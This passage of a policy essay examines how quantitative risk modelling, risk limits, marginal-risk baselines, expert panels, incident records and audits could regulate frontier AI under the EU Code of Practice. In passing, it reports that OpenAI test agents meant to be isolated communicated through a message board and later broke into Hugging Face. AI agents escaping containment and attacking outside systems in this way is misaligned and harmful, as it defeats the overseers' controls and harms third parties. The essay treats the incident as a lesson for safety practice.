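The 3% rule is a deterministic requirement, meaning that it applies however low the modelled probability of failure is. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine such requirements with probability estimates. In aviation, for example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that it would happen less than once in a billion hours.

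The two approaches make up for each other's weaknesses. If the analyst forgot a cause, like cause D in the earlier fault tree, the estimate can be far too low, but a backup system may still prevent the accident. Engineers can't add a backup for everything, and estimates help them decide where one is most needed.

Fixed requirements are hard to apply to an AI model itself. An aircraft engineer can show from the drawings that two control systems share no parts. AI models have no such drawings, because developers produce them by fitting billions of numbers to data and can't fully explain how the result works. Tests show what a model did in the situations they covered, but they can't prove that the model will never help with a biological weapon. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. The Code lists techniques that give "high-assurance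 quantitative safety guarantees" among possible safeguards, but signatories don't have to use them.

Developers can apply fixed requirements more easily to the systems around a model than to the model itself. A company could ban hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet, however low the estimated risk of escape. Someone independent would have to check that the machines are actually isolated, since OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

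### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues suggest setting a limit, in percentage points, on any increase in the probability that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage. A company would then use a risk model to find the capability level at which its AI would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, which the company would use for most of its decisions.

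In this order, the company would decide what is acceptable before seeing the estimate, so a bad result would be harder to excuse. It could also apply the same limit to different dangers. Otherwise, a threshold for hacking and one for biology may allow very different amounts of harm.

The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a launch. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that companies may produce artificially low estimates to stay under a limit. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them can easily steer the overall estimate. Capability thresholds don't avoid the problem of bad estimates, because a threshold derived from a wrong risk model will also be wrong, and the mistake will be harder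 to see.

Copying a number from another industry is the most common way to set a limit. Many regulators allow a risk of death of 1 in a million a year for any one individual. For accidents that kill many people, however, practice varies enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths:

| Limit for 1,000 deaths | Acceptable, per year | Unacceptable, per year |
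|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion |

The acceptable levels of risk differ by a factor of 100,000, so a developer could find a precedent for almost any limit it wanted. These limits also apply to particular activities within one country, whereas an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world.

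In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic without AI is already 16 in 10,000, well above the British "unacceptable" level. If a regulator applied such a limit to total risk, even a harmless AI model would fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend applying the limit to the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger. In Righetti's AI scenario, the increase is about 98 in 10,000, far above both countries' limits, so a regulator wouldn't need to settle which limit is right for an AI system that powerful.

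More recently, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, proposed tiers based on expected harm, each with safeguards attached. As an illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The tiers would use numbers where the data allow, as in cybersecurity, and representative scenarios for harms such as damage to the information environment. Tiers based only on capabilities, which the Code allows, would be a last resort.

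Caputo and colleagues would also weigh an AI model's benefits against its risks, but they admit that nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough. Maritime regulators have used company revenue as a measure of benefit. They calculated how much revenue aviation earns for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped to make it.

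### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues call the question political and note that governments have so far left it to the companies. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which deals with high-risk uses of AI such as emergency response, argues that engineers shouldn't settle the question alone. It proposes that the public deliberate on acceptable failure rates and that standards bodies then turn the results into technical rules. This process would take time, and people may never agree on a number for events that have no accident record.

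*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that delay in setting a limit also does harm. Because society has never agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, it says, promoters of the technology have been able to use arms-race reasoning instead and lower safety standards. Whether or not that explains the companies' choices, they already decide how much risk to accept with each launch. A public limit would at least let people outside the company debate that decision.

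### Comparing a model with its rivals

Many developers prefer to assess marginal risk, another name for uplift over a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers were inconsistent in their policies about which one they meant.

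*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase.

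There is a good argument for considering marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, blocking their requests to a second model may protect very few people. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses it to decide how strictly to test models that anyone can download. Models that exceed the best closed models would face the most intensive checks, while those well below that level would face only light ones. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later.

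The argument depends on conditions that often don't hold. Williams and colleagues point out that criminals may not know about the rival model, may find it hard to run or may gain by using both models together. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a rival's model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model that does the same will harm more people. And a company usually can't see enough of a rival's safeguards to know whether they are weaker.

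Small increases can also add up. Suppose a regulator accepts any new model that adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, compared with the models already on the market, and each new generation adds 0.5 in 10,000. After seven generations, the risk is 3.5 in 10,000 above the pre-AI level, although every model passed. With a limit of 3 in 10,000 above the pre-AI level, the seventh generation would have failed.

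European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a French principle known as GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This keeps risk from rising above a level that regulators have already accepted. No regulator has accepted the risk from today's AI models in this way, and a baseline that includes those models rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor has killed more people.

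The Code doesn't make clear whether a signatory may use a competitor's model as its baseline. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It has no equivalent exemption for safeguards against misuse. A signatory also couldn't use a reckless rival's model as the "safe reference model" that reduces its workload, because it would have reason to think that model's risks unacceptable.

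A limit measured from a fixed pre-AI baseline would stop the gradual rise, but it would have to cover all developers together. If ten companies could each add 3 in 10,000 to the risk, together they could add about 30 in 10,000. The regulator would need to divide the limit among developers, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 faults. That would be harder for AI, because new developers keep entering the market and some of the risk comes from models used in combination.

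### Which figure has to pass

Even a precise limit leaves room for dispute if the estimate is uncertain. Suppose that a model may add at most 3 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a catastrophe. The developer's experts give a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 20 in 10,000, meaning that they are 95% sure the risk is no higher than 20. Their uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values. Its mean depends on how wide the curve is:

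width = ln(20 ÷ 1) ÷ 1.645 = 1.82

mean = 1 × e^(1.82² ÷ 2) ≈ 5 in 10,000.

The median is below the limit, but the mean and the 95th percentile are above it. The same estimate therefore passes or fails depending on which figure the rule uses. On this curve, the true risk has a 27% chance of exceeding the limit.

The median is the worst choice. A median of 1 in 10,000 means only that the experts think the risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it, and the median stays the same even if the possible values above it become much higher. The table compares the original estimate with two others that have the same median.

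| State of the evidence | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests reduce the uncertainty | 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Original estimate | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| New doubts increase the uncertainty | 1 | 12 | 40 |

*All figures are chances in 10,000 a year.*

Under a rule based on the median, the developer would pass in all three cases and have no reason to pay for better tests. Under a rule based on the mean, better tests could turn a failure into a pass.

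If the experts' curve is right, the mean can also be read directly as the overall chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, with all their uncertainty included. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose mean estimates for its 1986 safety goals. But the mean depends heavily on the tail of the curve, where the experts know least. In the table, doubling the 95th percentile from 20 to 40 more than doubles the mean.

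A rule based on the 95th percentile is stricter than one based on the mean in all three cases, and even the developer with better tests would fail it. In other cases it is more lenient. Suppose a developer is 96% sure that its model has no hidden abilities. If the developer is right, the risk is practically zero, and if it is wrong, the risk is 100 in 10,000. The 95th percentile is then practically zero, so the developer passes, but the mean is 4 in 10,000, so it would fail a rule based on the mean. Value at risk had the same flaw, because it didn't count losses beyond the cut-off.

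A regulator could therefore require the mean to stay below the limit and use a high percentile as a safety margin. The right percentile depends on how long the regulator would delay useful models to avoid a dangerous mistake. The Code doesn't specify a statistic, so a signatory could compare its median of 1 with a limit of 3 and present the difference as its safety margin.

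## What would make risk modelling good enough to regulate with?

A regulator could use risk models to choose which safeguards to demand, or to judge whether a launch is acceptable. Choosing safeguards is easier. Experts at the workshop behind the research agenda by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods give only a lower limit on the risk, because they leave out many ways harm could occur. If a developer models three of ten plausible attacks and finds expected damage of €60 million a year, the AI Office can see which of the three most needs attention, but not whether the total for all ten is €70 million or €600 million.

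Ziosi and colleagues list 11 unsolved problems in risk analysis. Experts lack a consensus on five of them, such as how to make a risk model comprehensive. Another four arise because traditional risk management fits advanced AI badly. For example, there is no accepted way to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies in one risk model. The other two, independent assessment and monitoring after launch, remain unsolved because people fail to do what they already broadly agree on. Those two could probably improve soonest, because they need money and rules more than new research. Ziosi and colleagues name developers among the people who should solve every problem except how to keep outside assessors independent.

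### What a risk model should contain

The Code doesn't prescribe a format for risk models. Under the European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors will write a reporting template for risk assessments that use the tests they develop. A template for risk models would need at least the six entries below. The example again uses the ten criminal groups, and its sources and range are invented.

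| Entry | Example | What the AI Office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Extortion of large companies by criminal groups over 12 months, compared with a world without this AI model. Excludes state hackers and AI agents that act alone. | Whether the developer justifies each exclusion |
| Pathway | Groups get access to the model, attempt attacks, get past defences and cause losses | Whether every step has an estimate |
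| Parameters and sources | 10 groups (police records). Attempts per group rise from 2 to 3 and success from 5% to 10% (expert panel). €20 million per success (insurance claims). | Whether the sources support the figures |
| Dependence | Groups that succeed more often also attack more often | How far the result moves without this link |
| Uncertainty | Uplift of €40 million a year, 90% range €10 million to €150 million | Which parameter causes most of the width |
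| Disproof | 40 or more attempts in a year, or 7 or more successes in 30 attempts | Incident records |

The last entry makes the risk model testable. If attempts are independent and average 30 a year, as predicted, chance alone will produce 40 or more in only about 5% of years. If the success rate is 10%, the chance of seven or more successes in 30 attempts is less than 3%. If a year reaches either limit, the developer should have to revise the risk model or explain why not, even though the result wouldn't prove the model wrong. These limits will miss some errors. If the true average were 45 attempts a year, the count would still be below 40 in about one year in five.

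The dependence entry has to be selective, because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be linked, and a developer can't estimate that many links well. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat all the parameters as independent. A developer can instead list the few links most likely to matter and run the calculation with and without them.

The baseline in the scope entry will need careful documentation if it includes rival models. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they may invoke clauses on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

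### A shared library of scenarios

If every developer writes its own scenarios, the AI Office can't tell whether two estimates differ because the AI models differ or because the developers imagined different attacks. A shared library of scenarios would rule out the second explanation. Cybersecurity has a common vocabulary in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking tactics, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control.

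The Commission's tender is the closest thing to a library. It has six lots: one for each of the four risks that the Code specifies, one for "sociotechnical" risks and one for software to test AI agents. For each of the five risk lots, contractors will hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. The research organisation FAR.AI is leading three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SaferAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and GovAI is among the subcontractors. This is SecureBio's second large government contract for biological threat tests, after one from the United States (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks (*AI safety project work*, 2026).

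The whole tender is worth €9 million (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025), and the EU's Digital Europe Programme is funding it (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). If the six lots were equal, each would receive €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. That money also has to pay for developing tests, briefing the Commission and sometimes running uplift studies. At SaferAI's price of $10,000 per scenario, human estimates for 20 scenarios would cost $200,000. A contractor could afford this once or twice, but not for every major release.

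The contractors' new tests will be private to the Commission, but the tender's task list does not specify who will see the risk models. Publishing at least outlines of the models would directly affect signatories, who must take into account relevant information that the AI Office publishes.

A library also needs common units of harm, and existing ones conflict. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If those are equivalent, one death counts as $20 million. Righetti's comparison of 12,000 deaths with $100 billion implies about $8 million per death. A scenario with 100 deaths would count as $2 billion in damage on the first scale and about $830 million on the second, so it would exceed a $1 billion threshold only on the first. Reporting deaths and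 money separately would be simpler, and would leave the conversion rate to whoever sets the limit.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public index that sorts 19 benchmarks into the Code's four risks. The index shows that shared indicators are feasible, but it reports scores rather than estimates of harm in deaths or euros. Switching from average to worst-case scoring lowered the 18 AI models' scores by between 14 and 37 points. Users of a shared library would also need to agree on choices like this.

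The library should hold several risk models of the same scenario, built by different teams. Jackson and colleagues compare this with climate science, where researchers combine the results of many models. Two teams' estimates of the damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet both teams might find that better filters would reduce it more than slower access would. The AI Office could act on that ranking of the two measures, but not on either damage estimate.

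### Expert panels that keep up with releases

SaferAI's human panel spent eight weeks on one scenario, and few of the experts SaferAI approached took part. Money alone won't solve this, because few people know both a field such as virology and how people use AI in it. Jackson and colleagues expect such people to become more common.

A standing panel could do most of its work before a launch. Its members would estimate the effect of AI models much more capable than current ones, so that a developer with new test results would only have to look up the matching estimate. After a change, the panel would reconsider only the estimates it affected. If new evidence concerned one of the ten quantities in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, each expert would redo five estimates instead of 50.

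The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a standing panel of experts, but mostly about AI progress in general rather than the steps of an attack. The Commission's tender covers workshops, but its task list doesn't include a standing panel.

Superforecasters and language models could fill some of the gaps. Workshop participants were unsure whether superforecasters could judge questions such as how much an AI model helps with one technical step of a hack. Language models are quick and cheap, but Jackson and colleagues warn that policymakers may distrust their estimates even if these are as good as people's. Language models are probably most useful for first-draft estimates that experts then correct.

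### When to revise a risk model

Under the Code, developers must update their Model Reports after certain events, but they have a lot of freedom in judging whether a change is material. Triggers set in advance would reduce that freedom. The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to revise a risk model, but they generally preferred triggers to a fixed calendar alone. A yearly review may come too late when AI is advancing quickly and waste effort when nothing has changed. Jackson and colleagues name four plausible triggers:

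- the release of a significantly more capable AI model;
- a new kind of attack;
- a new test result;
- the failure of an important assumption.

The last of these works only if the developer has written down its assumptions. A log of assumptions would list, for each parameter, the evidence, a confidence level and an event that would cast doubt on it. Suppose a developer's risk model had assumed that AI agents in separate test environments can't communicate. That assumption failed on 26 May 2026, when OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board. A rule tied to the assumption would have required a new estimate then, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

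A capability jump could trigger a revision when a model solves harder tasks than any the experts considered, because their estimates no longer apply to it. Keeping a log takes little work compared with running a panel, and developers could start now. The AI Office could use the tender's regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing techniques to tell when a revision is due.

### Incident records that can change an estimate

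To update a success rate, an analyst needs records of failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose experts put the rate at 10%, with as much confidence as if they had seen five successes in 50 attempts. Investigators then record another 50 attempts, of which ten succeed. The new estimate is 15 successes in 100 attempts, or 15%. If the investigators had recorded only the ten successes, the analyst couldn't calculate a rate from their records.

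Useful records would also show how far each attack got, which defences it faced, what it cost and whether the attackers used AI. Existing sources rarely have this detail. Common databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it, and estimates of damage vary widely. The problem will get worse as criminals start using AI routinely, because attacks without AI will become too rare to supply a baseline. This data may be impossible to recover if nobody collects it in the next few years.

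The AI Incident Database and the OECD's similar monitor are the closest public prototypes, but both rely on voluntary reports. Developers have better evidence in their usage data. The AI Office told signatories in July that analysing how people use a model can be part of monitoring after launch and feeds into the risk assessment.

Governments have so far paid mostly for methods. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned methods for identifying and monitoring risks from the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Contracts Finder (2026) lists the six-month contract at £348,959, and Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists RAND Europe as the supplier. The work concerns AI that infrastructure operators adopt, so it may reveal little about attackers. The Commission's contractors will brief it on incidents, but their task list doesn't include a database. The Future Society has proposed a network through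 which governments and companies in several jurisdictions would jointly detect and respond to incidents.

### Independent audit

Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with set limits before certifying a launch. The Code has no certification step. It requires that outside evaluators test AI models, but testing a model's abilities doesn't check the developer's reasoning about how those abilities could lead to harm.

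The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for risk. Signatories must assign four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (checking that risk management works). The analysis includes a checklist for assigning them. An internal assurance team can catch mistakes, but it still works for a company that wants to launch its model.

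Outside auditors can also depend on the company they assess. Ziosi and colleagues describe external assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, having the regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. An AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

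Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. SaferAI, where several of the report's authors work, rates developers' frameworks and is helping to build risk models for the AI Office. That doesn't break the rule, since the client is the regulator, but if SaferAI then audited a developer that used another method, it would have an obvious reason to favour its own.

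An auditor also needs access. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks, but developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets. An audit of a risk model may be easier to arrange, because the auditor mainly needs the calculation, the sources and the rejected scenarios, and can check much of the work without access to the AI model's internals.

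Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, and the Commission is seeking experts on "embedded evaluations" in its *Call for participants*. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers such access necessary but not sufficient, because companies also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The choice of which scenarios to leave out of a risk model would belong in that classification.

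The UK's Find a Tender service lists offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of the AI Security Institute's own risk assessment methods. If auditing a developer cost about the same, auditing ten of them once would cost about £640,000, and rerunning their tests would cost much more.

### Sharing risk models that are too dangerous to publish

Suppose a developer discovers a new way in which AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It describes the scenario in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office but not to other developers, so they can't test their own models for it. Publishing the scenario would warn them but might also help an attacker.

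Jackson and colleagues favour several levels of disclosure. The public would see the main findings, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and figures. The structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. But an attacker may learn from the structure alone which obstacle matters most, so for some biological scenarios even the outline should probably stay confidential.

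Workshop participants also wanted a trusted intermediary that belongs to neither government nor industry. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with their regulator. AI developers have a similar reason to hesitate, since the AI Office can use what it learns to seek a fine.

Disclosing a danger can also create legal risk if the developer has no safeguard ready. A "safe harbour" would protect those who report a danger in good faith. It should cover the reporting but not excuse a company that then ignores the danger.

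Nobody appears to be building such a channel for risk models. The closest thing is The Future Society's proposed register of state-of-the-art methods. The Commission's task list includes private tests but no exchange between developers.

### Should risk modelling come before more tests or safeguards?

Jan and Charbel argue that more AI safety researchers should work on risk modelling. They think it is neglected, that the Code gives outside research legal force, and that risk models can show which tests are worth running. They also think that tests and safeguards already attract many researchers, and that outsiders have less influence over companies' safety frameworks.

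The argument that risk modelling is neglected has weakened a little since they wrote in November 2025. SaferAI has published its cyber models, and the Commission is paying for others. Their search counts also miss work under other names, such as threat modelling. But workshop participants still described the field as under-resourced in 2026. The legal argument is weaker than they suggest, because a single paper probably doesn't bind a signatory.

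The best of the three reasons is that risk modelling can guide testing. SaferAI's malware pilot led its researchers to prefer uplift studies to further hacking exercises, and Righetti's bioterrorism model implies that even a perfect laboratory trial would leave most of the question unanswered. In both cases, a fairly cheap exercise showed how much an expensive test could settle.

Risk modelling also depends on testing. Jackson and colleagues think modellers rely heavily on expert judgement partly to compensate for poor tests, and a risk model without good test results is mostly opinion. It therefore makes sense to sketch a risk model before paying for a large trial, then use the trial to improve it. This supports starting with modelling, but doesn't show that modelling should receive more money than testing.

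Jan and Charbel list four objections and answer two of them directly. One is the lack of data on unprecedented disasters, to which they reply that developers can measure abilities as AI gradually improves. That reply covers the early steps to a disaster but not the last ones, and it fails if abilities improve suddenly. Jackson and colleagues argue more modestly that a risk model should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty and doesn't have to predict the future. Even an unquantified model can reveal a missing safeguard.

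Companies may also have better unpublished risk models. Jan and Charbel answer that outsiders can criticise the public ones and that companies have little incentive to produce more. METR's review of Anthropic's February report partly supports them, since additional non-public material didn't make the case adequate. Still, outsiders may be duplicating the companies' work, and only the AI Office can find out.

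They don't specifically address the worry about information hazards. Disclosing different amounts of detail to different audiences partly addresses it, but leaves fewer people able to find a risk model's mistakes. A volunteer who wants to contribute in public would do better to work on cyber crime or loss of control than on pathogens.

The remaining objection is deep uncertainty, and how much it matters depends on the decision. Suppose experts estimate that an AI model adds between €10 million and €300 million of harm a year, and that a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard is then worth between €5 million and €150 million a year. If it costs €2 million, the developer should install it at once, since waiting for a better risk model would only delay it. If it costs €50 million, the decision depends on where in the range the true figure lies, and a few more expert panels at $10,000 each would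 be worth paying for.
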